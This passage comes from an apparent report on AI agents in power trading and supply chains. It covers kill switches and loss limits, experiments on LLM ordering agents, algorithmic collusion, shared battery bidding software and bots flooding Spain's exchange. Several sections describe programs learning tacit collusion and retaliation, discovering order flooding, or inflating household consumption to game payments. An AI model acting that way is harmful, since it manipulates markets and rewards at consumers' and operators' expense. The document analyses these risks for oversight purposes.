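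### Falling back to a simple controller

After an agent is stopped, the company must still meet its obligations. One solution is to switch to a simple controller whose behaviour engineers have checked in every state the battery can reach. This is much easier to do for a few fixed rules than for a learned policy. The controller might deliver the energy the company has already sold, buy only enough to cover those sales, and make no other trades.

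A separate monitor decides when to switch from the learned policy to the simple controller, and it must switch while the simple controller can still restore enough charge. To deliver 17.6 MWh from 18:00, the battery must start with 18.76 MWh. Charging at full power adds 2.345 MWh per quarter-hour. If the learned policy has let the charge fall to 10 MWh, switching at 17:00 leaves four quarter-hours, enough to reach 19.38 MWh. Switching at 17:15 leaves three, enough to reach only 17.04 MWh. The monitor therefore has to calculate whether recovery is still possible, because it may be too late once the battery is visibly short.

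The simple controller earns less than the policy it replaces, which gives traders a reason to switch back too soon. It also fails if it relies on the same faulty charge reading. Freight has no equally safe default. In the Hamburg example, leaving every container on its existing route would cost €15,000 per container if the strike went ahead, so the fallback has to be a planner with enough time and information to take over.

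### Protections at the exchange

Exchanges run their own checks, since one company's mistake can distort prices for everyone. FIA describes price collars, which hold or reject orders outside a moving band around a reference price. An exchange may also pause trading briefly if prices move too far within a few seconds, or for several minutes after larger moves over a longer period. A pause gives people time to find an error, but it can also use up the time left to trade before power is delivered. In Germany, trading in power for 18:00 ends at 17:55, so a five-minute pause at 17:50 would leave no time to trade.

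Other rules limit the flow of orders. The EU's requirements for financial trading venues, as reproduced by Better Regulation, include a limit on each member's orders per second and a kill function that the venue can operate at a member's request. Several energy platforms told ACM that they also restrict how many orders a company may send within a few seconds. Spain's power exchange, OMIE, introduced monitoring and controls for trading bots in April 2022 after a surge in activity, according to ACER. The Spanish regulator still penalised three companies for flooding the platform with orders after that date, though the companies can appeal.

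The European Energy Exchange's *OTR Implementation Regulation* (2025) requires traders to keep an adequate ratio between their orders and completed trades. This discourages pointless orders, but FIA points out that exchanges calculate such ratios after the trading session, too late to stop a runaway program.

The clearing house, which guarantees payment between buyers and sellers, adds a cash limit. According to ECC (2026), which clears trades for EPEX SPOT and other exchanges, the Slovenian power exchange BSP rejects an order in continuous trading if the company might have to pay more than its remaining limit. If nobody has set a limit, the system treats it as zero, so forgetting to set one blocks purchases instead of allowing unlimited ones.

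This cash limit would not have stopped the 17,600 MWh order. ECC counts sales at positive prices as risk-free because the seller receives money, and BSP always accepts them. That makes sense for a clearing house concerned about unpaid bills, but a company that sells energy it cannot deliver owes money for the imbalance, which this limit does not measure. The limit also has to last from one settlement cut-off to the next, which can mean four or five days over a holiday weekend. If the company leaves it at the level needed for those days, it will be far too high on an ordinary weekday.

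ECC can also ask its exchanges to suspend a trading company immediately. But neither the exchange nor the clearing house knows what equipment the company is trading for, so only the company can set limits that fit its battery. An order for 200 MWh, for example, is normal for a large utility but ten times what this battery can hold. The connection tests that platforms require check whether a program communicates correctly, but not its trading logic.

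### What companies have in place

Most energy traders say they have the basic controls, which REMIT has required since May 2024. In ACM's 2024 study, of the 15 companies that used or were developing algorithms, 14 limited the volume of each order, 14 limited the positions of each strategy, and 14 had a kill function. Controls against repeated errors were less common. Seven companies limited the number of executions, and seven checked market or credit risk before a trade. ACM did not separately list a limit on cumulative losses, which was the only limit that worked in the frozen-feed case.

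All 15 companies said they tested their algorithms during development, and 13 said they did so after every change, but ACM did not check whether any of the controls existed or worked. The companies it interviewed had no fixed list of situations in which a trader must intervene and relied on the trader's judgement.

ACM (2025) then looked more closely, asking a group of companies which limits they used, who approved them and how they tested them. *Energy traders reduce risks of algorithmic trading, but additional improvements are needed* reports that all the companies said they used pre-trade controls, and most had someone independent approve or oversee their algorithms. But ACM found that the companies had only limited procedures for developing, testing, approving and monitoring algorithms. Some looked for irregular trading by hand and only occasionally.

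In the first study, all the companies told ACM that they had such procedures, to varying extents. The second study, in which ACM could read company documents, had less favorable results. The two groups of companies may have differed, and ACM does not say how many the second included, but documents are better evidence than survey answers. Neither study shows whether a limit would stop a faulty order in practice.

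Financial firms have had detailed rules for longer, but their record is also mixed. After a flash crash in Nordic markets, ESMA and national regulators reviewed pre-trade controls across the EU in 2024. Most firms had built these controls into their trading, but ESMA found that practices often differed and were "not always robust".

### When limits are too wide

A company can have every control described here and still have little protection. ACM warns that controls may not be restrictive enough if their values are too high or too wide. With a loss limit of €50,000 instead of €2,000, the program would have placed 569 losing orders using the frozen feed before it stopped. At two orders a minute, that would have taken nearly five hours.

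Companies have an incentive to set loose limits. Traders complain right away when a limit blocks a profitable trade, but a limit that is too loose does no harm until something goes wrong. Limits are especially hard to set for power trading because real price spikes can look like errors. Limiting trades to within €15 of the last trade's price would catch many mistakes, but it could also stop a company from buying power during a shortage, when it most needs to.

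A rough calculation can help. Let g be the chance per day of a fault that runs until the loss limit stops it, F the extra share of normal days on which a tighter limit would halt trading by mistake, and C the cost of such a halt. Lowering the limit from H to L is worthwhile when:

g × (H − L) > F × C

If such a fault occurs once in 250 days, lowering the limit from €50,000 to €2,000 saves an average of €192 a day. If a mistaken halt costs the battery's owner a day's profit of €732, the lower limit is worthwhile unless it would halt trading on more than about a quarter of normal days. The saving would be smaller if a trader noticed the fault before losses reached €50,000, as somebody probably would in five hours.

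ESMA addresses wide limits by controlling who sets them and checking whether they work. It distinguishes soft blocks, which traders can override after a warning, from hard blocks, which they cannot override or avoid by splitting an order. Risk and compliance staff must take part in any change to a hard block. Someone independent of the traders must also monitor the alerts, and ESMA says the head of the trading desk does not qualify. Firms should base the limits on data, record their reasons, and consider the full range of signals that an AI model might send to the trading program.

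ESMA also expects firms to count how often each limit triggers. A limit that stops orders every day is probably too tight or is catching a fault that someone should fix. A count of zero could mean that the program works well or that the limit is too wide to matter. The company can check by sending the 17,600 MWh order and the frozen feed to a test copy of its system and recording which control stops each one and how much is lost before it does.

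This guidance applies to financial markets. One energy trader told ACM that some of the financial standards were unsuitable for energy, but other traders had already adopted them. The objection may be fair for some of the detailed requirements, but a hard limit and a record of how often it triggers seem as useful for a battery as for a share portfolio.

Even a well-chosen daily loss limit allows small losses to accumulate. A forecasting error that costs €1,900 a day never reaches the €2,000 limit, yet it adds up to €475,000 over 250 trading days. The company therefore also needs weekly and monthly loss limits, each well below the daily limit multiplied by the number of trading days in that period.

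## Do AI agents make good and consistent supply-chain decisions?

Preset limits stop an agent's worst orders, but the agent still makes every choice within them. Researchers have mostly tested those choices in simulated supply chains, where each language-model agent decides how much stock to order. None of these experiments tests rerouting, although a rerouting agent faces some of the same difficulties, such as slow deliveries and goods already in transit.

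### The Beer Game and the bullwhip ratio

In the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the first three order beer from the next company up the chain, and the factory decides how much to produce. Shipments typically take two weeks. The players cannot talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Each company pays for the stock it holds and pays more for orders it cannot fill on time. The players try to minimize the chain's total cost.

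Suppose each company keeps four weeks of its latest demand in stock or on order. Customers have been buying 4 cases a week and now buy 8. The retailer replaces the 8 it sold and raises its target from 16 cases to 32, so it orders 24. The wholesaler's demand has now jumped from 4 to 24. It follows the same rule and orders 104, with 24 to replace what it must ship and 80 to raise its stock from the old target of 16 to the new one of 96. A week later, the retailer orders 8 and the wholesaler orders nothing.

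This growth in order swings is called the bullwhip effect. The bullwhip ratio is the variance of a company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a ratio of 9 means orders swing about three times as far as demand.

People make the swings worse by neglecting the supply line, the goods they have ordered but not yet received. A player who is 20 cases short may order 20 this week and another 20 next week because the first order hasn't arrived.

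### Agents against student teams

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced the four players with language-model agents. They compared the agents' costs with those of 12 student cohorts at Georgia Tech, more than 100 people. In the best set-up, the agents' costs over 20 weeks averaged 652 across 30 runs, 80% below the students' mean of 3,207. The agents had a budget cap and could see the current week's customer demand. The model is listed as Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, in the text but as Qwen2.5 3B in an appendix table. The discrepancy matters because the researchers attribute good results to the reasoning ability of newer models.

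The students are a weak benchmark because a few groups lost control of their orders and pulled the mean cost up, even after the researchers dropped one group with a cost of 208,920. The agents' average cost was 80% below the students' mean but only 62% below the median group's cost of 1,735. The best group's cost was 695.5, nearly as low as the agents' average. GPT-5 mini without any help had a cost 33% below the students' mean but 23% above the median group's.

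In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar game 32 times per set-up, and their comparison with earlier human experiments shows the same pattern. In one of those experiments, the variance of people's orders averaged 8,434, compared with 39 for agents using DeepSeek-V3, but the median variance was almost the same, at 20 for people and 19 for agents. Agents may therefore be better at avoiding disasters than at outperforming a typical player.

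The choice of model made the largest difference in the experiments by Long and colleagues. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%. DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Microsoft's Phi-4 broke basic ordering rules in more than 25% of cases. Sharing the current week's customer demand with every agent lowered costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility helped GPT-4o mini further, but the more advanced models did worse with this extra information than with the current week's demand alone.

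The wording of the goal also affected costs. When the researchers replaced "minimize total costs" with an instruction to minimise a weighted average of backlog and holding costs, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44%. In their figures, the same change raised costs by 22% for GPT-5 mini and 70% for the Qwen model, although they call the effect on advanced models negligible. A company should therefore test an agent again after rewriting even one sentence of its instructions.

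### Different orders from identical runs

An agent can be consistent without being good. GPT-4o mini's costs were more than double the students' mean, yet they varied least between identical runs, with a standard deviation of 13% of the average. Llama 4 Maverick's costs were much lower, but their standard deviation was 46% of the average. In a longer game of 25 weeks, GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in its worst run, even though customer demand and the instructions were the same each time.

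Long and colleagues call the growth of such differences agent bullwhip. Let q(k, t) be the order that company k places in week t, counting upwards from the retailer, and let σ²(k, t) be the variance of that order across repeated runs with the same demand. Agent bullwhip occurs when the differences grow along the chain or over time:

- **Along the chain:** σ²(k, t) > σ²(k−1, t)
- **Over time:** σ²(k, t+1) > σ²(k, t)

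With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders in week 15 barely differed between runs, but the distributor's and factory's orders differed widely. The differences also grew from week to week, because an unusual order changes the stock and backlog that the next order depends on.

To separate the effect of customers from that of the agents, the researchers split the variance of an order into two parts:

Var(q(k, t)) = Var_D(E_ε[q(k, t) | D]) + E_D[Var_ε(q(k, t) | D)]

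Here D is the sequence of customer demand and ε is the randomness in the agents' decisions. The demand part, left of the plus sign, measures how much the average order changes from one demand sequence to another. The decision part measures how much orders vary between runs with the same demand. Decision bullwhip is the growth of the decision part up the supply chain.

Suppose the factory orders 8 and 12 in two runs with low demand, and 14 and 26 in two runs with high demand. The average orders are 10 and 20, and the variance of those averages is 25, which is the demand part. The variances within each pair are 4 and 36, which average 20, the decision part. The two parts add up to 45, the variance of all four orders. Better demand forecasts could reduce the demand part but not the decision part.

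The researchers then held customer demand at 4 cases every week, which removed demand as a source of variation. Orders still differed between runs, slightly at the retailer and much more further up the supply chain.

They also prove, for a simplified chain, that the decision part at company k is at least:

2 × [σ²(1) × Γ^(k−1) + σ²(2) × Γ^(k−2) + … + σ²(k)], where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ)

In this formula, σ²(j) is the variance of the randomness that company j adds, θ is the number of weeks of demand each company keeps in stock or on order, and λ is the weight its forecast gives to the latest order. If θ is 3 and λ is 0.2, Γ is 2.6. When every company adds randomness with a variance of 1, the minimum is 2 at the retailer and about 56 at the factory. The proof allows negative orders, which a real company cannot place, but it shows how small inconsistencies can grow large across four companies.

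### Why voting did not help

A common remedy for inconsistent answers is to ask the model the same question several times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and with 100 samples for every order, but neither reduced the differences between runs. Using the median answer instead gave similar results.

Their explanation is that the model lacks a stable ordering policy, so more samples repeat the same faulty reasoning. That explains bad orders better than inconsistent ones, since a fault shared by every sample would produce the same order each time. Close votes may explain the inconsistency. If a model chooses 8 cases in 55% of samples and 20 in the other 45%, then 20 still wins about one in six votes of 100 samples. The four agents make 100 decisions in a 25-week game, and one unusual order early on changes the situation for every later decision.

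### What a budget cap and training changed

A budget cap instead blocks the largest orders, such as those an agent might place after running out of stock. The researchers limited spending to twice total customer demand. They also trained Qwen-3 4B on the game with reinforcement learning. The table shows the results of 30 runs of the 25-week game.

| Qwen-3 4B | Average cost | Standard deviation, as a share of the average | Highest cost |
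|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Budget cap | About 1,240 | 12% | About 1,570 |
| Training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

The 12% and 13% results are too close to rank with only 30 runs, but both are clearly better than 26%. Training has the advantage on cost. The cap also lowered weaker models' costs in the 20-week game, by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, though Llama's costs still varied by 37% between runs. Setting the cap was easy here because the researchers knew total demand in advance. A company would have to estimate demand, and a cap based on a quiet year could block necessary orders in a busy one.

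In training, the researchers ran groups of complete games and compared the costs that followed each order. An order's score was the amount by which its costs fell below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If an order led to costs of 40 when the average was 60 and the standard deviation 10, it scored +2, and training made similar orders more likely. The training games used random demand, so the standard test pattern was new to the model.

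The researchers trained one shared model on the experience of all four companies, then used a separate copy to run each company with only local information. When they instead trained a separate model for each company on its own costs, the supply chain performed worse than with no training. The reported results for the shared model also came from scoring each decision by the later costs of the company that made it, so the benefit seems to come from learning in all four positions. That would be hard to arrange among independent companies that keep their data private.

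### Orders in bursts and answers that never came

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested three small, recent models at low reasoning effort: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. The simulated supply chain runs from a retailer through a distributor and a factory to a supplier, and an order normally arrives after three periods. Each model made 288 decisions over six games of 12 periods. In half of the games, a fire stopped the supplier's production for three periods.

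The variance of the agents' orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand at the retailer and 13 to 179 times at the supplier. With a textbook ordering formula, it was 6 to 7 times at the retailer and 41 to 120 times at the supplier, so much of the amplification comes from the chain itself. Customers received at least 94% of what they ordered in every game, but the agents' chains usually scored lower than those run by simple rules, which means this service cost the companies more.

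Much of the variance came from ordering in bursts. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of decisions, then placed large orders, although the game has no fixed charge per order to justify this. A typical sequence of orders from a Luna retailer was 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12, 0.

The agents rarely broke the rules, whereas the older models broke them in a quarter of cases. The software blocked one order each from DeepSeek and Luna and seven from GLM, nearly all because the company could not pay. However, the agents were told that the software recorded violations, so the result may not hold for unmonitored agents.

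When Amar reran Luna's fire games with the same demand, the supplier's ratio in one game went from 8.0 to 134.2. The rerun changed the conclusion about the fire, which appeared to multiply swings at the factory by about six in one round of games but made almost no difference in the other. Three demand sequences are too few to say how a particular model responds to a disruption.

In the first round of the experiment, 22 of DeepSeek's requests and eight of Luna's failed because the answer exceeded a length limit or the account had sent too many requests. The software recorded each failure as an order of zero and a broken rule, which made the agents look more erratic and more prone to breaking rules than they were. After Amar raised the length limit, seven DeepSeek requests still failed because the model used its whole allowance on reasoning and never gave an order.

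A real ordering system could fail in the same way, and the supplier would see a sudden drop in demand. The software should record a missing answer as missing and place a default order, such as one calculated with a standard formula.

### A warning that raised costs

Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, tested four recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI, also at low reasoning effort. In normal weather, orders at all four companies in the chain varied less than customer demand. The chains still cost 4% to 77% more than one run by a simple formula. The two most expensive chains cost more mainly because they held more stock.

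The researchers then added a port between the factory and an importer. On day 11, every company received a warning that a typhoon had a 50% chance of closing the port. On day 15, an update changed the chance to 70% or 30%, and any closure ran from day 17 to day 19. Orders took four days to arrive, so after the first warning, only orders the importer placed on days 11 and 12 could get through before a closure.

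A closure would cut off about 12 units of supply. If the chance of a closure is 50%, the expected shortage is about 6 units, and a formula can raise the importer's target by that amount. The table compares this response with the agents' responses over the same 10 sequences of customer demand. The cost figures are averages over closures and false alarms.

| | Extra units ordered by the whole chain, when the update raised the risk | Change in average cost due to the warning |
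|---|---|---|
| Formula covering the expected shortage | 14.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 12.5 | +17.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 25.7 | +26.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.8 | +61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.1 | +169.4 |

The increases for Opus and Sonnet are clear, since their chains cost more with the warning on all 10 sequences. The increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance. The best formula covered only half of the expected shortage and saved 7.8, also a small amount. Even when the port did close, the warning did not lower the average cost of any agent's chain.

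One reason is that most of the retailers and wholesalers also stocked up, although the port does not supply them directly. Their orders took goods from the importer, the company that needed a reserve. False alarms accounted for 44% to 90% of the losses.

Sonnet's agents lost the most, although Opus's agents ordered more extra units during the warning. Joo and colleagues measured how much each agent reduced its orders when more goods were already on their way. Terra, Sol and Opus gave these goods 47% to 90% as much weight as stock on hand, while Sonnet gave them at most 27%. People in a classic experiment gave them 34%. Sonnet's agents kept ordering while the port was closed, and the importer's backlog tripled when the closure followed a storm update that had pointed towards it.

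An agent that reroutes freight could make a similar mistake with a strike warning. It might read the probability correctly and still move far too many containers.

### Where an ordering formula does better

Most companies do not need a language model to calculate how much to order, because formulas for this have existed for decades. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with these formulas on 1,320 cases of one company stocking one product. Some cases use invented demand, and others use sales records from the clothing retailer H&M. The score is profit as a share of what the company would earn if it met all demand and never held leftover stock.

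The formula alone scored 44.5% and Gemini 3 Flash alone scored 49.4%. Giving the model the formula's recommendation and letting it change the order produced the best result, 53.8%. The model helped most when deliveries were unreliable and a quarter of orders never arrived. In those cases, it scored 35.3% on its own and the formula scored 15.4%, because the formula could not detect lost orders. But when deliveries were reliable and demand varied randomly around a fixed average, the formula scored 80.2% and the model 65.3%, partly because the model treated random variation as a shift in demand.

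The model also responded too little to costs. A company should hold more stock when a lost sale is expensive compared with storage. As the researchers raised the profit per sale relative to the storage cost, the share of periods with stock left over rose from 47% to 60% under the formula, but only from 74% to 76% under the model.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *AIM-Bench* that most of the five models they tested had a related fault, which they call anchoring on average demand. If average demand is 100 but high profit margins make 150 the best order, a fully anchored model still orders 100. GPT-4o came close to this. Telling Qwen-2.5 to reflect before answering reduced its anchoring from 70% to about 26%, which in this example would raise its order from 115 to about 137. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did not anchor, but it had the largest bullwhip effect of the five in the Beer Game, so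 a model that places single orders well may still perform poorly in a supply chain.

Models can also produce rules that make no sense. In an example from *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026), GPT-4o stated that a warehouse could hold at most 80 units, then recommended restocking to 80 whenever stock fell to 89 or below.

Baek and colleagues also had 69 people play three of the cases. When people saw the model's recommendation and reasons and then chose the order themselves, they scored 53.4%, compared with 48.2% for the system alone. When they could only give the model general guidance every four periods, the score was 46.4%. People helped partly by noticing lost orders that the model had missed. Human review worked better here than in the experiment where programmers approved most dangerous commands, but these participants managed one product at a time and had to choose every order instead of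 clicking through a long list of requests.

### Why the results seem to disagree

The studies disagree partly because they tested different models. All five models in Zhao and colleagues' study produced a bullwhip effect, while the four newer models in the typhoon study did not in normal weather. But using a newer model is not enough to prevent large swings, because the small models in Amar's experiment were also recent and produced very large ones. Both November studies used low reasoning effort, so neither shows how more reasoning would change the results.

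The bullwhip ratio also depends on how steady customer demand is. An agent that alternates between ordering nothing and ordering twice the average demand would have a ratio of 2.4 in the typhoon study, where demand ranges evenly from 0 to 8. The same agent would have a ratio of 36 if demand ranged evenly from 9 to 15, which is close to the range in Amar's game. Zhao and colleagues use another measure, the ratio of standard deviations between neighbouring companies. Their figure of 13.78 for Qwen-2.5 would be about 190 as a ratio of variances.

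Shared information helped in some experiments and hurt in others. Jiang and colleagues found that showing agents the other companies' stock and backlogs made orders steadier for every model. In Zhao and colleagues' study, sharing information cut Qwen-2.5's ratio from 13.78 to 4.45, but GPT-4o began to copy its partners' orders. Long and colleagues found that data on stock and goods in transit often made the swings worse. A company therefore has to test which data help its own agents.

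A better model can harm the supply chain as a whole if only one company has it. When Jiang and colleagues gave a stronger model to one company upstream of the retailer, that company's costs fell but the chain's total cost rose. The effect disappeared when all the companies shared information.

Agents' decisions also vary with their instructions and limits. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025) told agents to be risk-averse, risk-neutral or willing to take risks. The risk-averse agents produced the largest swings because they ordered extra stock for safety, and the risk-neutral agents produced the smallest. A budget cap would have blocked some of those extra orders, so results with and without a cap are hard to compare.

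How good the agents look depends mostly on what they are compared with. Long and colleagues report large savings compared with students but do not compare their agents with an ordering formula. In both November studies, simple rules usually did better than the agents.

### What the simulations leave out

The Beer Game has one product, one supplier for each company and fixed delivery times. A real company can buy from another supplier, pay for faster delivery, raise its prices or call its supplier. Any of these could stop a shortage from spreading up the chain. Real purchasing software also usually calculates a recommended order, whereas most of these agents had to work one out unaided. In these respects, the experiments may make agents look worse than they would be in practice.

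In other respects, the games are too easy. The stock figures are always correct, every order is for the same product, and the agents never have to read contract changes from scanned documents. Most games last 12 to 40 periods, too short to show whether small differences keep growing over a year. The agents in a game also usually share one model, while a real supply chain would combine different models, formulas and people.

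A company can test an agent under conditions closer to its own by replaying its past demand and deliveries and running the agent many times on the same weeks. It should include false alarms and failed requests, and compare the agent's results with those of the formula it already uses. But as in simulated trading, other companies cannot react to the agent's orders.

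## What happens when many agents act at once

In a real market, rivals react, and programs that are safe on their own may cause harm when they interact. Agent bullwhip is one example within a supply chain.

In a simpler case from 2011, two Amazon sellers let programs price a textbook called *The Making of a Fly*. One program charged 1.27 times the average price of its competitors and the other charged 0.9983 times the lowest competing price, according to *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*, a staff paper from the AEMC, which makes Australia's electricity market rules. Either rule would have been harmless against a seller with a fixed price, but together they raised the price by about 27% each time both programs updated, until it reached $23 million, which takes 52 rounds from a starting price of $100.

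Nobody had to buy the book, but households cannot easily stop buying electricity.

### Language models in a neighbourhood power market

*Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) simulates 10 households that sell solar power to 10 others. Every household can also trade with the utility, which pays 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and charges 20, so any price in between leaves both sides better off. In each of 100 daily rounds, buyers and sellers name their prices. An auction matches the highest bids with the lowest offers and sets one price for all trades, halfway between the last bid and the last offer it matched.

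GPT-5 mini chose the price for each of the 20 households. Its instructions included the household's role, the utility's two prices and the household's last 10 results, and told it to maximise its gains over future rounds. They did not mention working with other households.

The auction price rose from about 14 cents per kWh to 18 and was still rising when the simulation ended. The increase cut buyers' savings from about 6 cents per kWh to 2 and raised sellers' gains from about 4 cents to 8. Lotfi and colleagues explain that sellers took each successful sale as a sign that they could ask for slightly more. Buyers kept accepting because even a small saving was better than paying the utility 20 cents.

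The researchers compare these prices with a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. They put the equilibrium price at 15 cents, the midpoint between the utility's prices. But when supply equals demand, as it did here, other prices can also be equilibria. Eighteen cents is one, because if every household names that price, a seller who asks for more loses the sale and a buyer who offers less has to pay the utility 20 cents. The rise to 18 cents therefore shows that sellers took most of the gains from trade, but not that they colluded.

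The language model may not be the main cause either. Lotfi and colleagues also tested a much simpler program that tries different prices and mostly repeats the one that has earned the most. Its price settled at about 16.5 cents, so about half of the 3-cent rise above the midpoint appeared without any reasoning about other households.

Households would still have a reason to choose the language model. It completed far more trades in the first 40 rounds, while the simple program was still experimenting, and it adapted at once when the researchers raised both utility prices by 7 cents. That test mixed both kinds of program with a third that bid at random, but the researchers reported only the trades and gains, so it is unclear whether the price would also climb when neighbours use different programs.

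### How to tell collusion from high prices

Tacit collusion means that competitors keep prices high without agreeing to. Much of the worry that software could learn to do this goes back to Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), whose simulated sellers used reinforcement learning. The programs learned by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to collude. Fish and colleagues (2024) studied the same question for language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*.

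There is also evidence from real petrol stations. AEMC cites a study of German stations, in which profit margins rose by an average of 9% after stations adopted pricing algorithms, and by 29% where only two stations shared a postcode. People can also raise margins without algorithms, as in Perth, where petrol retailers raised theirs by up to 57% over several years by following BP's price increases.

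High prices alone do not prove collusion. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), a study of pricing algorithms, argues that such programs simply read market signals and pursue a long-term goal. In electricity, a plant may also be able to charge more because the power lines into its area are full and no one else can supply the area.

In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) tried to separate these explanations. They simulated four power plants on a small grid, each with a reinforcement-learning program that set its bids over 100,000 rounds. They ran 18 versions with different demand, costs and line limits. Prices rose much further above the competitive level when the lines had limits.

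The researchers then chose the three most suspicious markets and forced one plant in each to bid for the highest immediate profit. In two of them, rivals cut their bids, which reduced that plant's profit, and later raised them again. Such retaliation can sustain a price cartel without an agreement, because a plant that undercuts the others gains at first but loses more later. In the third market the rivals did not retaliate, so its high prices probably came from the limits on the lines.

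When the researchers retrained the programs with almost no memory and little weight on future profit, the retaliation disappeared but bids generally stayed high. So the grid accounted for part of the price even in the two markets that looked collusive.

The researchers picked the markets where they most expected collusion, so finding it in two out of three doesn't show how common it would be in general. Demand and costs also stayed fixed during each simulation, which made it easier for the programs to learn about their rivals. During training, the part of each program that scored its decisions could use joint information about the market that real competitors would keep from one another, although the bidding itself used only each plant's own history.

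### Rivals with the same software

The best evidence from a real power market concerns competitors that buy their bidding software from the same supplier. In Australia's main electricity market, large batteries bid for every five-minute interval. Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, matched 42 of them to 11 software providers and studied bids from April 2025 to February 2026. Two products, Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic, handled about two thirds of these batteries' capacity.

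Eschenbaum looked for moments when some of a battery's energy was priced too high to sell. He lowered that price to the market level and recalculated the whole market, including the value of keeping the energy for later. If the change would have raised the owner's profit, a program that served only the owner should have made the sale.

Suppose the sale earns the owner $300 but lowers the market price by $2 per MWh. Rivals with the same software are selling 200 MWh, so they lose $400. The program makes the sale if:

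owner's gain − λ × rivals' loss > 0

Here λ is the weight that the program's behaviour gives to the rivals. The result is $300 when λ is 0, so the program sells, and −$100 when λ is 1, so it holds the energy back.

In the evening peak, the real bids fitted a λ close to 1 only where one provider's software ran about 30% to 70% of the battery capacity priced near the market level. Below 30%, there was no sign that batteries held back for one another. Above 70%, a single owner usually held most of the capacity, so there were too few separate firms to test.

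Eschenbaum checked the result against 500 artificial groups of similar batteries that used different providers. None explained the bids as well as the real groups did. The test measures behaviour and does not examine the code, so it cannot show how the software came to bid this way.

The estimated cost to consumers is $5.5 million a year, which is small for a market that supplies most Australians, but it may grow as owners build more batteries. Separate firms received 83% of the benefit to other batteries, so a competition authority that looked only at who owns the batteries would miss the problem.

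Before this study appeared, Declan Kelly argued in RenewEconomy's *It's been a bad few months for battery bidding algorithms* that tacit collusion was unlikely in Australia because owners set their own limits, their contracts give them different goals, and a battery can profit by acting differently from the others. Modo Energy (2025), an industry analyst, similarly finds that batteries with the same software can earn very different amounts. These arguments fit the results below a 30% share but look weaker above it. Eschenbaum thinks owners rarely override the software because its calculations are so complex.

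### How bots flooded the Spanish exchange

Agents can also profit by interfering with the exchange. Spain's energy regulator, CNMC, fined three companies for flooding the exchange OMIE with orders. The companies allegedly profited from this on the continuous intraday market, where they sold power to France.

When more capacity became available on the border, Spanish sellers could reach French buyers who were willing to pay more. At the time, OMIE's queue was first-come, first-served. If a French buyer wanted 50 MWh at €200 and the next-best price was €120, the seller at the front earned an extra €4,000, and a rival could not get ahead by offering a lower price.

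According to ACER, the companies' bots sent large numbers of orders, most of them allegedly not genuine and without the details that OMIE required. The aim was to burden the exchange's computers while they formed the queue, so that the companies' real orders would come first. In its decision on Neuro Energía, CNMC describes 21:49:59 as the critical moment, because the exchange took the order of prices then, before it paused trading for an auction.

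The table gives the fines from CNMC (2024) and ACER's *REMIT breaches* (2024).

| Company | Period of the alleged flooding | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Neuro Energía | 23 August 2022 to 15 March 2023 | €1,081,502 |
| Gesternova | 30 September to 30 December 2022 | €6 million |
| Axpo Iberia | 30 September to 30 December 2022 | €1.5 million |

In its review of the first quarter of 2026, ACER still described the decisions as subject to appeal, and such appeals can succeed. In an unrelated case dating back to 2013, a Spanish court annulled a €25 million fine on Iberdrola for alleged price manipulation, according to Iberian Lawyer's *DLA Piper advises Iberdrola on CNMC fine annulment*.

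Flooding the exchange with orders works best for a company that does it alone. If several do it, they partly cancel one another's advantage, and the exchange slows down for everyone. Changing the rules was probably a better remedy than asking each company to hold back. Since 4 March 2023, OMIE has ranked orders by price, so a seller can no longer get ahead of a cheaper offer just because its order arrived first.

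### Could a program discover manipulation by itself?

ACER describes the Spanish bots as tools for a strategy, which suggests that people chose the tactic. A learning program could end up using the same tactic without understanding the exchange's computers. Suppose it can vary how many orders it sends and is scored on each day's profit. If its sales happen to earn more on days when it sends more orders, it will learn to send more.

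A trading program could learn to flood an exchange with orders only if it were allowed to send many orders that it later withdraws, and if it experimented on the real exchange or in a simulator that slows down under load. Most simulators probably process every order instantly, so flooding them would bring no reward. A limit on orders per second would keep the program from trying the tactic. A language model might not need to experiment, because its training data could include reports of the Spanish cases.

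Some forms of manipulation would be much easier to discover. Britain's Demand Flexibility Service pays households to use less electricity than usual when supply is short. *AI deployment in electricity networks* (Yu, 2025), an independent review for the British government, examines how to use AI safely in the power system. According to the Chinese news report *AI蓄意偷电* (凤凰网, 2026), the full review, published in September 2026, warns that algorithms could raise a household's usual consumption to earn larger payments.

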